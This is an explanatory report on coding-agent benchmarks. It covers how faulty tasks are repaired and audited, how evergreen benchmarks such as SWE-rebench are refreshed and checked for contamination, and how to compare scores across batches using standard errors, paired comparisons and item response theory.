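So the model must have passed at least a few dozen tasks that reviewers considered unfair or misleading. The reviewers may have been too harsh on some, since an agent can sometimes infer an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. Broken tasks raise some scores and lower others, and these errors don't necessarily cancel out. A model that remembers more of the fixes will pass more of the unfair tests.

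### Correcting an old benchmark

The most direct remedy is to repair the faulty tasks. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging problems flagged by automated reviews. One repaired task asks for a list of the applications on a Mac. Under the old description, agents had to keep application names exactly as the system returned them, but the hidden test required "Sample" instead of "Sample.app". No agent had solved the task before Dan and colleagues corrected the description, but all five systems they tried afterwards solved it.

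Capable agents help find faults like this. A weak agent may never get far enough to expose a bad test, but when a strong one writes a reasonable patch and fails, someone can investigate why. Dan and colleagues ran agents on every task, examined the failures, and found 39 suspect tasks that they had missed when comparing the descriptions with the tests. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of CORE-Bench's 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20 once agents were good enough to reach them.

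Automated review still misses some defects. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports a trial on 34 tasks from a benchmark under development. The automated process flagged 14 tasks, and people confirmed that 12 of these were defective. The human reviewers also found defects that the process had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a task with two plausible correct answers.

Claude Opus 5 resolves all but four of the 642 tasks in V2 (99.4%), so the benchmark can no longer rank the best models. Dan and colleagues argue that it can still help someone choose between cheaper models, which score noticeably lower. They add that a company can use it to check whether an update has damaged its agent, because a failure on a task that every recent system solves probably means something is wrong.

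Correcting the tasks doesn't undo any memorization of them. The fixes in V2 are older than the models tested on it, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions don't address memorization. The near-perfect scores show that the repaired tasks are solvable, but they don't show how well the same models would do on unfamiliar tasks.

Separate repairs also produce competing versions. *One to More, More to One* (2026) removes 113 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and keeps 618, while V2 keeps 642 and rewrites many of them. Dan and colleagues mention another version that revises 102 tasks. People who report a "SWE-Bench Pro" score now have to say which version they used, or readers can't make the comparisons that were the reason for keeping the tasks fixed.

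### Publishing the audit with the score

The 618-task version excludes a task only if someone has published evidence against that task. Only one of its 113 exclusions is credited to OpenAI's audit, although OpenAI considered at least 200 tasks broken. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either of its 2026 audits, so nobody else can remove the same tasks or check the decisions. OpenAI had released all the reviewers' judgments for SWE-bench Verified in 2024.

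Ganhotra proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone publishing a score would also report how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, what unstated requirements the tests impose, what precautions they took against leaks, and how uncertain the result is. They would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark known to be cleaner.

He wants companies to do the same for their internal benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 included a score of 73.1% on a private benchmark called Expert-SWE, but no information about its tasks or how anyone had checked them.

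An audit trail lets readers judge a score and lets other researchers build on the review. It can't prevent contamination, and a public list of a test's unstated requirements could itself end up in training data. Publishing the trail is probably worth that risk for a set that is already public, since the fixes are online anyway.

### Hidden tasks and newly written ones

If a benchmark's builders keep some tasks private, models can't learn those tasks from the web, and the builders can compare results on the private and public tasks. If scores rise much faster on the public ones, memorization or tuning is a likely cause. Deng and colleagues held out 858 tasks for this purpose.

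Hiding a task helps less if its solution is already public, as it is for these 858, because a model may have trained on the original pull request without ever seeing the benchmark. Vrdoljak and colleagues at the freelance network Toptal avoid this in ExpertCrowd-SWE by having engineers write both the request and the solution. Each engineer starts from a recent version of a project they know well and may not use a bug that someone has already fixed in public. Of the 100 tasks, 24 are public and 76 remain hidden.

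They also compared the tasks with nearly 500,000 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%, and the seven models' scores spanned 35 points. Four of these models score within one point of each other on DeepSWE, another benchmark of specially written tasks. However, Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current leading models, which partly explains the low scores. They also give partial credit, which distinguishes between models that rarely complete a task.

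This approach takes a lot of expert work. Thirty-nine engineers contributed, but the final tasks come from only 17 of them. The projects are public, so models may know the code well even though they haven't seen the requested changes. Outsiders can examine the 24 public tasks but have to trust Toptal about the other 76. The hidden tasks also pass through AI companies' servers whenever someone tests their models, so their secrecy depends partly on how those companies handle the data.

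Private tasks can still become too easy, because keeping answers out of training data doesn't stop models from getting better at the work. Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping test data private made little difference to whether a benchmark became saturated, though only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to add new tasks and periodically retire the public ones, which would turn their static benchmark into an evergreen one.

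## How does an evergreen benchmark stay current, and are its tasks really unseen?

Maintainers of an evergreen benchmark have to find changes, build environments and label tests at every refresh, rather than just once as for a static benchmark, and they have less time to check the results. Nebius has described its routine for SWE-rebench in detail.

### One refresh of SWE-rebench

Suppose the shop's software is a public Python project. A customer reports the comma problem on 6 May 2026, and a developer merges the fix on 20 May. In June, the SWE-rebench team collects May's tasks.

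The team starts with GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and looks for issues that developers have already resolved. In the 2025 version of the process, Badertdinov's team accepted a pull request only if it resolved a single issue, edited tests as well as other code, and changed at most 15 files. An issue from May that is still open in June has no reference patch, so a fresh batch probably contains a disproportionate number of problems that could be fixed quickly. Badertdinov estimates that accepting pull requests without an issue would give eight times as many candidates, but someone would then have to write the descriptions.

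Next, an agent installs the project and its dependencies in a Docker image. This is easier for a month-old task than for a five-year-old one, because the packages the developers used are still current. In 2025 the team used a fixed sequence of steps instead of an agent. A model picked out files such as the README, wrote an installation recipe from them, and revised the recipe if it failed. This method worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories.

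In a later trial on 103 tasks, with one attempt per task, the fixed sequence set up 12% correctly and the best agent, using the same model, set up 27%. With ten attempts per task, the fixed sequence reached 16% and the agent 63%.

The team then labels the tests by running them with and without the reference patch, as in SWE-bench. It also records the exact version of every installed package so it can rebuild the environment later.

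Language models screen the tasks for common defects, such as descriptions too vague to act on, but they miss many. For the 2025 collection, the team trained a model on human reviewers' judgments of SWE-bench tasks. The model was 79% accurate at classifying whether descriptions were clear, slightly below the 80% from giving every description the more common label. It was 67% accurate at classifying whether tests were fair, compared with 56% from always giving the more common label.

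The team keeps 10% more tasks than it needs at this stage because some defects appear only when an agent attempts the task. People then check that the final tasks are solvable and hard enough to distinguish between models.

Finally, about thirty models attempt each task five times with the same agent harness, so a batch of 50 tasks requires about 7,500 attempts. The leaderboard reports the average share of tasks resolved, the share resolved at least once in five attempts, and the cost. Each month, one or two models' runs are invalid, for instance because of errors at the company hosting the model. The team needs fixed rules about which attempts to repeat, since repeating only the failures would give a model extra chances.

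### How few changes become tasks

Nebius has published the yields for two large collections that it built with this kind of process. *SWE-rebench V2* describes the second:

| Stage | First collection (Python) | Version 2 (20 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests at the start | About 450,000, all linked to issues | 29,511,758 |
| After filtering for linked issues, tests and suitable repositories | About 153,400 | 583,809 |
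| Tests run and at least one goes from failing to passing | 21,336 | 41,349 |
| Description judged clear | Labelled, but none removed | 33,049 |
| Same test results in three runs | No such stage | 32,079 |

Version 2 turned about 7% of its filtered candidates into working tasks, compared with 14% for the first collection. It had to handle many more build tools and gave the agent only one attempt per repository. The agent worked out the setup on each repository's newest task, and the team reused that setup for older tasks, some from 2014.

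The agent set up 21,692 repositories for about $1,900 in model use, or roughly nine cents each. Building and testing the 583,809 candidates took about 26,400 hours of computer time, and the finished images occupy about 29 terabytes.

Running the models also takes considerable GPU time. In 2025 the largest model on the leaderboard, DeepSeek-V3, took about seven hours to attempt 294 tasks once on two machines with eight high-end GPUs each. Five such runs would take about 560 GPU-hours.

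Version 2 uses three models to judge each description and removes the task if any of them flags it as unclear. In a trial of the chosen instructions, a single judge was right about 83% of the descriptions it flagged, but it flagged only 10% of those that human reviewers had considered unclear. Three judges should catch more, but many unclear descriptions probably remain.

The new version also adds warnings to tasks with suspected defects, such as tests that require a name the task doesn't state. In a small sample, the model GLM-4.7, given three attempts, solved 34% of the tasks without warnings and 6% of those with them. Users can remove the suspect tasks or, for some defects, give the agent the missing names.

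More than 120,000 additional tasks come from pull requests with no linked issue. A model wrote their descriptions from the pull request and its code. Another model checked 509 of these descriptions and flagged 23% for revealing some implementation details and 2.4% for explicitly giving away the solution.

### Other sources of new tasks

SWE-bench-Live also draws on public issues, but builds a separate environment for each task. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes its builder, RepoLaunch, which uses two agents. The first tries to install the project as it stood at the base commit, and stops when it judges the environment ready or runs out of steps. The second runs the tests and sends any failures back to the first for another try. Building an environment for each task takes more work than sharing one across a repository, but it suits projects whose requirements have changed over time.

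CursorBench uses Cursor Blame, a tool that traces committed code back to the request someone gave the agent. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains that Cursor collects these pairs of requests and solutions from its engineers' daily work and cleans them. If the shop's developer had typed "prices with commas break checkout" to Cursor's agent and committed the result, the request would become the task description and the committed code the reference solution. This method misses sessions in which the engineer gave up and committed nothing.

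The tasks have grown as the agents have improved. cozypet notes in *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain* that the reference solutions contain roughly twice as much code in the third version as in the first. According to Epoch AI, Cursor also publishes the average number of tokens and steps each model uses per task. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Cursor's own model scored 63.2% in May 2026, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8%.

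The K Prize, a contest funded by the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski, adapts SWE-bench's collection process to gather a new test set only after entries close and the models are final (Konwinski, 2024, *konwinski prize*). Konwinski offered $1 million for the first open-source system to exceed 90%. The first round closed in March 2025 with 616 teams (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*).

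TechCrunch's *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* reports that the winner scored 7.5%. It explains that the entries ran offline with limited computing power, which favoured smaller models. The score therefore can't be compared directly with the much higher scores of large commercial models on SWE-bench. This kind of contest also excludes companies that won't hand over their models.

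### Whether the updates arrive

An evergreen benchmark is only as fresh as its last update, and the plans and the records don't always match:

| Benchmark | Planned schedule | Recorded updates |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | Monthly | Monthly batches until at least June 2026 |
| SWE-bench-Live | Monthly | First release in May 2025, one update in June 2025 |
| CursorBench | Numbered versions | Version 3 in March 2026, 3.1 by May, then 3.2 and 4.0 |
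| K Prize | Every few months | First round closed in March 2025 |

In March 2026, the latest update listed on the SWE-bench-Live site was still the one from June 2025. The team may have added tasks since then without announcing them there. *DARE*, a November 2026 study of software repair, still describes the full set as continuously updated.

But *DARE* itself uses SWE-bench-Live Lite, a fixed subset of 300 tasks, because fixed tasks are easier to rerun. Its leaderboard covers tasks dated January 2024 to April 2025, so even the newest were about a year and a half old by then. Reporting a score on this subset means using SWE-bench-Live as a static benchmark.

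Meta's Harvest benchmark needs updates for a different reason, since its old tasks stop working as the surrounding code changes. If updates to SWE-rebench stopped, it would still be usable as a static benchmark because its saved images would still run.

### Which models could have seen the fix?

Whether a task is unseen depends on the model as well as the task. A company usually announces a training cutoff, the date of the latest text in a model's main training data. After the main training, the company spends weeks or months on further training and testing before releasing the model, and the further training may include material from after the cutoff.

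The shop's issue dates from 6 May 2026 and its fix from 20 May. Five imaginary models show the possibilities:

| Model | Training cutoff | Release | Could it have learned the fix in training? | Was the issue open before the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 January | 2 April | No, because neither the issue nor the fix existed | No |
| B | 31 January | 12 May | No, unless the developer had published a draft | Yes |
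| C | 31 January | 15 July | Only if later training used newer material | Yes |
| D | 10 May | 1 August | Only if later training used newer material, but it may know the issue | Yes |
| E | 30 June | 1 September | Yes | Yes |

SWE-rebench uses the last column. It marks a result as potentially contaminated if any issue is older than the model's release, so only model A's result is unmarked. The rule is stricter than necessary for B and probably for C, but anyone can look up a release date, whereas outsiders can't check what a company used in later training.

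Under this rule, a score published in the week of a model's release can't count as clean. Model B came out on 12 May, so some of May's issues are older than the model. Its first fully clean batch contains June's issues, which the team collects in July.

A model's training data may include the fix for an issue opened after the model's release. Developers sometimes have a fix on a public branch before anyone opens an issue, so a benchmark builder should also check the date of the fix's earliest commit. A company may also update a model without changing its name, and then the original release date no longer applies. Testing a dated version of the model avoids this second problem.

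The K Prize avoids most of these problems because each entry is already final when the organisers start collecting issues. Its entries also run offline, so they can't look up the fix during the test. An agent with web access could find the shop's fix on 21 May, even if its model finished training in January.

Badertdinov's team looked for signs of contamination by comparing models' scores on tasks from January 2025 with their scores on tasks from March and April 2025. Models that had memorised the January tasks should have done worse on the later ones. Nine of the 13 model configurations did slightly better on the later tasks, and only GPT-4.1 showed a clear drop, from 31.1% to 26.7%. This is weak evidence that most of the models had not memorised the January tasks, since the later tasks may simply have been easier.

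The difference between benchmarks was larger. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 resolved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified but only 21.3% of the March and April tasks. The team suggests that contamination may have inflated some of the older scores. But people had screened the SWE-bench Verified tasks, while the automated SWE-rebench process probably let in more tasks that no agent could solve.

### New tasks in familiar code

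Even when a fix is newer than a model, almost everything else in the repository can be older. Liang and colleagues point out that AI companies often train on the same public repositories that benchmark builders use, so a model may have learned a lot about a project before anyone opens the issue.

The fix may also resemble older code. Developers often copy a repair from one version of a project to another, or solve a problem that a similar project solved years ago. Many programs have had to remove commas from prices, so a model could write the shop's fix without having seen it. A date check can rule out that a model trained on a particular pull request, but the model may still have trained on a nearly identical older one.

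A model's familiarity with the repositories is most misleading when a few well-known projects supply most of the tasks, because the score is then a poor guide to how the model performs on other code. SWE-rebench's first benchmark drew 294 tasks from 169 repositories, whereas SWE-bench drew its tasks from only 12.

DeepSWE spreads its specially written tasks even more widely. It has 113 tasks in five programming languages, with a median of one per repository, according to a conference summary from AI Engineer (2026).

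### How published tasks become training data

When a benchmark team publishes a batch of tasks, AI companies can use them as ready-made training material. Tasks with a working environment and automatic tests are well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behavior that led to success.

Nebius publishes its large task collections for training. Badertdinov says that leading AI companies trained on the first one. It included the 294 tasks from the original benchmark, so a company that trained on all of it also trained on the benchmark. Version 2 is also a training set, and its tasks date from 2014 to 2025, so a high score on them would be weak evidence of how well a model handles new code.

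A public evergreen benchmark needs a steady supply of new tasks because later models may have trained on the old ones. A batch from May can give a clean comparison of models released before May, but not of those released the following year. Keeping the tasks private wouldn't hide the fixes, but companies would have to build the environments themselves to train on them.

### Private code on other companies' servers

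Like Toptal's hidden tasks, the private code behind CursorBench passes through other companies' servers during testing. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* says Cursor runs all models through the benchmark, so each model supplier's servers receive the requests and every file the agent reads. Cursor can keep the reference solution and grading tests private, but a correct answer from the model may be just as useful for training.

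A task can be exposed even before it enters the benchmark. The engineer who made the original change was using an agent, so the company that supplied the agent's model may already have received both the request and the accepted solution. An agreement limited to benchmark runs would not cover this earlier exposure.

A company that builds a private benchmark needs contracts that forbid its model suppliers from training on its code and limit how long they keep it. These terms should cover everyday use of the models as well as testing. The company can run open-weight models on its own machines to avoid sending its code to a supplier.

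Compliance with contracts is hard to verify from outside. One partial check is to hold back some tasks until a new model arrives, then compare the model's scores on those tasks and on similar ones that suppliers have already received. A large gap would be a reason to investigate.

### Fresh tasks have had less checking

People had months or years to find the faults in the static benchmarks. A monthly batch of tasks is most useful in its first few weeks, before newer models can train on it, but people outside the team have little time to examine it in that period.

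The most common fault in evergreen benchmarks is probably a mismatch between the task description and the tests, as it is in static benchmarks. Collecting newer issues does not prevent this.

Several teams have used language models to look for such mismatches:

- *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) had two models read each task's description and tests. Both flagged the tests as too demanding in 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public SWE-Bench Pro.
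- *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, a training set of past pull requests. In 1,091 of them, or 48%, the tests rejected a reasonable alternative fix.
- *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, or 26%, left out something an agent needed to know, although people had written and reviewed them specially.

The SWE-Gym audit has the strongest evidence, because its agents wrote the alternative fixes and ran the tests on them. Models judged whether each alternative was reasonable, so some judgments may be wrong. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* also had a model loosen the flagged tests, and 61% of the patches that had failed only the evaluation tests then passed.

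These percentages come from different methods, so they can't be used to rank the benchmarks. But three developers had reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified, which shows that careful screening still leaves many faults. An automated monthly process is unlikely to do better. SWE-rebench's 10% reserve would be too small if even a fifth of the tasks that reach the trial runs were faulty.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examined one form of the problem, in which tests depend on a newly invented name. It selected 26 SWE-rebench tasks in which the developers had introduced new names. In nine of them, the code and the tests shared a name that the agent had no way of knowing. Because the tasks were selected this way, nine in 26 is a poor estimate of the rate across the whole benchmark, but the result shows that fresh tasks can have the same fault as old ones.

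A benchmark can tell the agent the names that the tests use, but it can easily reveal too much. In a SWE-Bench Pro task from Ansible, a tool for managing computers, the tests call a new function named get_best_parsable_locale. The agent needs to know that name, the file the function belongs in and the inputs it takes. The full hint also specifies which command to run, which settings to prefer and which error to raise, making it 13 times as long as a hint with only the necessary details.

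Short hints seem to work almost as well as longer ones. On 131 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 91 when it received only the names shared by the code and the tests, which averaged 1.2 per task. With broader selections, averaging up to 17.2 names per task, it resolved between 92 and 95. SWE-rebench V2 generates such hints automatically but adds a brief description of each function, which is more likely than the names to reveal the solution.

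A fuller audit every month might be feasible. Dan and colleagues spent 404 hours judging the suspected faults in 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. At that rate, a batch of 50 would take about 28 hours, plus time for repairs. The SWE-rebench team already has failed attempts from about thirty models each month, so it could start with the tasks that the strongest models fail every time.

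## Can scores from different months be compared?

The tasks in an evergreen benchmark change between evaluations, so the scores alone can't show whether the agent got better or the tasks got easier.

Suppose an agent solves 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. Nobody changes the agent, but April's batch has more easy tasks than May's:

| Batch | Share of easy tasks | Share of hard tasks | Score |
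|---|---|---|---|
| April | 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70% |
| May | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60% |

The agent seems to have lost ten points. The change in tasks can also hide real progress. If an update raised the agent's success rates to 95% on easy tasks and 55% on hard ones, the new version would score 71% on May's tasks, almost the same as the old version's 70% in April.

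Some of this difficulty drift is chance, since one month's merged fixes may happen to be simpler than the next month's. Builders also cause it when they choose tasks. Cursor deliberately makes its tasks harder. The SWE-rebench team keeps tasks that are hard enough to distinguish between models, which means excluding more of the easy ones as models improve. If a team always picked tasks that the best models solve about 60% of the time, the top score would stay near 60% no matter how much the models improved.

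### SWE-rebench in January and February 2026

The SWE-rebench team ran many of the same models on its January and February batches. AI-Radar (2026), a news site, reports most of the January scores, and SWE-rebench (2026) lists the rest on its own leaderboard:

| Model or agent | January (48 tasks) | February (57 tasks) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
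| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |
| Claude Code, using Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 58.4% | +5.5 |

These models probably didn't all improve so much in a month, especially since several are open-weight models whose files don't change after release. February's tasks may have been easier, but the team also changed three rules that month. It removed the worked examples from the agent's instructions, dropped the limit of 80 steps per task, and began telling the agent the names of functions that some tests call. It kept the 128,000-token limit on how much text a model can consider at once, which Badertdinov and colleagues set in 2025.

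The step limit probably explains little of the rise. When the team doubled it to 160 for GPT-5 at high effort in September 2025, the score rose only from 36.3% to 38.3%. In February, Qwen3-Coder-Next took about 154 steps per task, nearly twice the old limit, but gained only about as much as Opus 4.6.

Claude Code's smaller gain suggests that some other change to SWE-rebench's agent harness helped. Claude Code has its own harness, so the worked examples and the step limit didn't apply to it. However, the team reports turning off Claude Code's web search for February, which could have lowered its score. Running a few models on January's 48 tasks under February's rules would separate the effect of the rules from that of the tasks.

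Some changes affect only one company's models. In September 2025 the team tried letting GPT-5 keep its earlier reasoning from step to step, but left the result off the leaderboard because it hadn't set up the other reasoning models to do the same. By the November batch, this was the standard setup for all OpenAI models. Any difference between OpenAI's scores before and after that change may therefore be partly due to the new setup.

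### How far chance can move a score

Even if the rules and the general difficulty stay the same, a small batch may contain an unusual number of tasks that suit an agent. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For an agent with a pass rate of p on n independent tasks, it is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a pass rate of 60% on 110 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 110) = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, about 9 points. If someone drew many such batches from the same supply of tasks, about 95% of the scores would be within 9 points of the agent's true rate.

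When two scores come from separate batches, both have this uncertainty. For batches of equal size, the margin for the difference is about 1.4 times the margin for one score:

| Tasks in each batch | Margin for one score of 60% | Margin for the difference between two batches |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 13.9 points | 19.6 points |
| 110 | 9.2 points | 12.9 points |
| 500 | 4.3 points | 6.1 points |
| 740 | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |

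A team would need about 740 tasks in each batch to detect a five-point improvement from one batch to the next. At 50 tasks a month, each batch would take almost 15 months.

By this standard, the 13.6-point rise for Opus 4.6 between January and February could be due to chance, since the margin for batches of 48 and 57 tasks is about 19 points. The scores of all eight entries rose, but this doesn't rule out chance, because the entries attempted the same tasks and a lucky draw of easy ones would have raised every score.

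The SWE-rebench team has since moved to larger batches. According to AI-Radar, the batch for March, April and part of May 2026 had 110 Python tasks. The larger size cut the margin of error for a single score from about 14 points to 9, but it also meant including older tasks. A model released in mid-April is newer than the March tasks, so the team's rule would mark its score on the whole batch as potentially contaminated.

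### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Comparing two agents task by task, as Vrdoljak and colleagues did on ExpertCrowd-SWE, usually gives a smaller margin than comparing scores from separate batches. Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same 110 tasks:

| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves it** | 52 | 14 |
| **A fails** | 6 | 38 |

A solves 66 tasks (60.0%) and B solves 58 (52.7%), so A leads by 7.3 points. The 90 tasks on which they had the same result don't affect the lead. It comes entirely from the 20 tasks that only one of them solved, and the standard error of the lead depends mainly on those:

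√(14 + 6 − (14 − 6)² / 110) / 110 = 0.040

The 95% margin is about 7.9 points, compared with 13 for separate batches. A's lead is still slightly smaller than the margin, so it could be due to chance. Two equally good agents would split 20 such tasks 14 to 6 or more unevenly about 12% of the time.

This calculation requires the result for each task as well as the total. If A alone had solved 30 tasks and B alone 22, the lead would still be 7.3 points, but the margin would be about 12.8. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a leaderboard publishes only percentages.

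Many models on leaderboards score too closely for a small batch of tasks to rank them reliably, as with the top three on Meta's Harvest. In SWE-rebench's February batch, 7.3 points separated the first entry from the twentieth. In January the SWE-rebench team wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking "substantially outperforms" Kimi K2.5, when its lead was 5.9 points, or fewer than three of the 48 tasks. In February K2.5 finished 1.1 points ahead.

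### Tasks from the same repository

The formulas above assume that an agent's results on different tasks are independent. This is often false for tasks from the same repository. A model that gets a project's date handling wrong may fail every task that involves dates, and a model with detailed knowledge of the project may pass most of its tasks. Ten tasks from one repository therefore provide less information about an agent's general ability than ten tasks from ten repositories.

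A benchmark's margin of error can be much larger when its tasks are related. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) compares the margins of several coding benchmarks. One of them, SWE-Milestone, grades 98 patches, which would give a margin of about 10 points if the patches were independent. But they come from only seven repositories, and each one builds on earlier work in the same project, so Cuadron and Gupta put the margin at 29.8 points.

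Statisticians often estimate the equivalent number of independent tasks by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tasks per repository and r is the correlation between results in the same repository. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 repositories, or about 42 each. Even if r were only 0.05, the 500 tasks would be equivalent to about 164 independent ones, and the margin of error at a 60% pass rate would grow from 4.3 to 7.5 points. SWE-rebench's 57 February tasks came from 46 repositories, so the adjustment would make almost no difference there.

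Cuadron and Gupta calculate margins for their own benchmark by resampling whole repositories. They draw 140 repositories at random from the benchmark's 140, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. After many draws, the spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on which repositories the builders happened to choose. This method doesn't require guessing the correlation.

### What repeated runs can and can't fix

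SWE-rebench publishes a standard error with each model's average over five runs. In February, Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% with a standard error of 0.66 points. That looks far more precise than the standard error of 6.3 points that the binomial formula gives for 57 tasks.

The 0.66 describes how much Opus's average would vary if it attempted the same 57 tasks again, while the 6.3 describes how much its score might differ on another 57 tasks of the same kind. The 6.3 is therefore the relevant figure for predicting how Opus would do on next month's tasks.

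More runs would hardly reduce the margin of error. Opus solved 34 of the tasks in all five runs, never solved 17, and solved the other six in only some runs. Repeating the runs gives a better estimate for those six but doesn't add tasks. With a single run, the 95% margin would be about 12.4 points, and even an unlimited number of runs couldn't bring it much below 11.6.

Repeated runs help more when comparing agents on the same tasks. Luck may explain some of the 20 tasks that only A or only B solved, and several attempts at each would show which ones. Repeated runs also help more with inconsistent models. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 24 tasks every time and another 18 only some of the time, so its score on a single run is a less reliable estimate of its average than Opus's is.

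### Rerunning old models on new tasks

The simplest way to link two batches is to run an old model on the new tasks. If the unchanged model scores ten points lower on them under the same rules, the new tasks are probably harder, and an analyst can take this into account when judging newer models.

Cursor's scores show why this is necessary. On version 4.0 of CursorBench, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.8% and its predecessor, Opus 5, scored 46.6%, so the newer model is 11 points better. On version 3.2, Opus 5 scored 70.0% at its highest effort setting. Comparing that score with Opus 5.5's score on version 4.0 would make the newer model look 12 points worse.

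| Model and effort setting | Version 3.1 | Version 3.2 | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 Max | 72.9% | 70.5% | | |
| GPT-5.5 Extra High | 64.3% | 58.4% | | |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | 56.1% | 27.7% | |
| Opus 5 Max | | 70.0% | 46.6% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | | 67.2% | 41.7% | 40.9% |
| Opus 5.5 Max | | | 57.8% | 58.1% |
| Sonnet 5.5 Max | | | 55.5% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon High | | | 52.9% | 56.5% |

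A correction based on old models assumes that the new tasks are harder by about the same amount for every model, which is only roughly true. Between versions 3.2 and 4.0, scores for the 26 combinations of model and effort setting on both lists fell by 21.0 to 28.9 points. Correcting by the average fall of 25 points would make some scores wrong by up to four points, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring entries.

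Badertdinov's comparison of January 2025 tasks with those from March and April has the same problem. GPT-4.1 lost 4.4 points and Llama 4 Maverick gained 3.7, but scores rose by only half a point on average, which makes the two sets look equally hard.

The size of a lead can change as well. Terminal-Bench ran six models on versions 2.1 and 3.0 of its command-line benchmark. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on the older version (83.8% to 78.9%) and by 12.7 on the newer one (33.8% to 21.1%). When both models solve most of the tasks, the better one has little room to pull ahead. Grok 4.5 also dropped from second place on the older version to fourth on the newer one.

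Rules can change along with the tasks, as on SWE-rebench. For version 4.1, Cursor changed some of the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time. Sonnet 5.5 Max led Gemini 4 Argon High by 2.6 points on version 4.0 but trailed it by 2.1 on version 4.1. Either change, or chance, could have caused the reversal. Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful, but its results page doesn't give the number of tasks, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

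The agent harness may also change while the version number stays the same. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), a page that tracks Cursor's published scores, cites a warning in Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5.2. Cursor attributed part of that model's score to improvements in its instructions and harness, so the score may not be comparable with earlier ones.

### When the old models are gone

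Rerunning old models costs money and is impossible once a company withdraws them. SWE-rebench's February table has scores for 34 entries and none for another 63, mostly older models that the team had stopped testing. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting tied for second among the leading entries in January, but the team retired it in March, and it has no February score.

On CursorBench, GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model with scores on all three of versions 3.2, 4.0 and 4.1. A direct link from 3.2 to 4.1 therefore depends entirely on how well that one model represents the rest. An analyst could instead link 3.2 to 4.0 through one group of models and 4.0 to 4.1 through another, but the errors in the two links would add up.

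Open-weight models are more dependable for linking scores across months, since anyone can save the weights and run the model years later. Saving the files each agent produces also helps. Terminal-Bench does this and grades the files in a separate container, so if the maintainers correct a test, they can regrade old files without rerunning the agent. This works even for a withdrawn model, but only on tasks it has already attempted.

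A team can also link scores from different months by running new models on old tasks. The SWE-rebench collection that Andriushchenko published includes saved images, so anyone can test a 2026 model on a 2025 batch. But if the new model has trained on those tasks or their fixes, the old batch will look easier than it was.

### Keeping a secret set of common tasks

A benchmark team can include the same secret tasks in every monthly batch instead of keeping old models. If a new agent does about as well as an old one on the secret tasks but scores lower on its month's new tasks than the old agent did on its own, the new agent's month probably had harder tasks. The team can make this comparison from the old agent's saved results, even if that agent is no longer available.

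This method assumes that the secret tasks are as hard for a new agent as they were for an old one of equal ability. A leak breaks that assumption. Suppose there are 50 secret tasks, and an old agent solved 25. A new agent of equal ability would also solve 25, but ten of the tasks are in its training data. It solves all ten from memory instead of the five it would otherwise have solved, and finishes with 30. The new agent looks ten percentage points better. If both agents scored 50% on their own months' tasks, the team would also wrongly conclude that the tasks had become harder.

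Cursor discloses that an earlier copy of its private codebase was mistakenly included in Grok 4.5's training data. Grok 4.5 scored 66.7% on version 3.2, level with Opus 5 at the same effort setting, and Cursor says it can't tell exactly how much the leak helped. Common tasks are especially exposed to leaks because every tested model receives them again in every batch.

Common tasks can also stop being useful without leaking. Once the best agents solve nearly all of them, they can't show further progress, and an old environment may stop working. A team can replace a few tasks at a time, as long as each new common task is used alongside the remaining old ones for at least one batch. The common set also has to be reasonably large, because with only 20 tasks, one lucky success raises the score by five percentage points.

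### Estimating difficulty and ability together

School examinations have a similar problem, since pupils in different years sit different papers. Examiners often use *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each pupil at the same time. The simplest version, applied to agents, is:

probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

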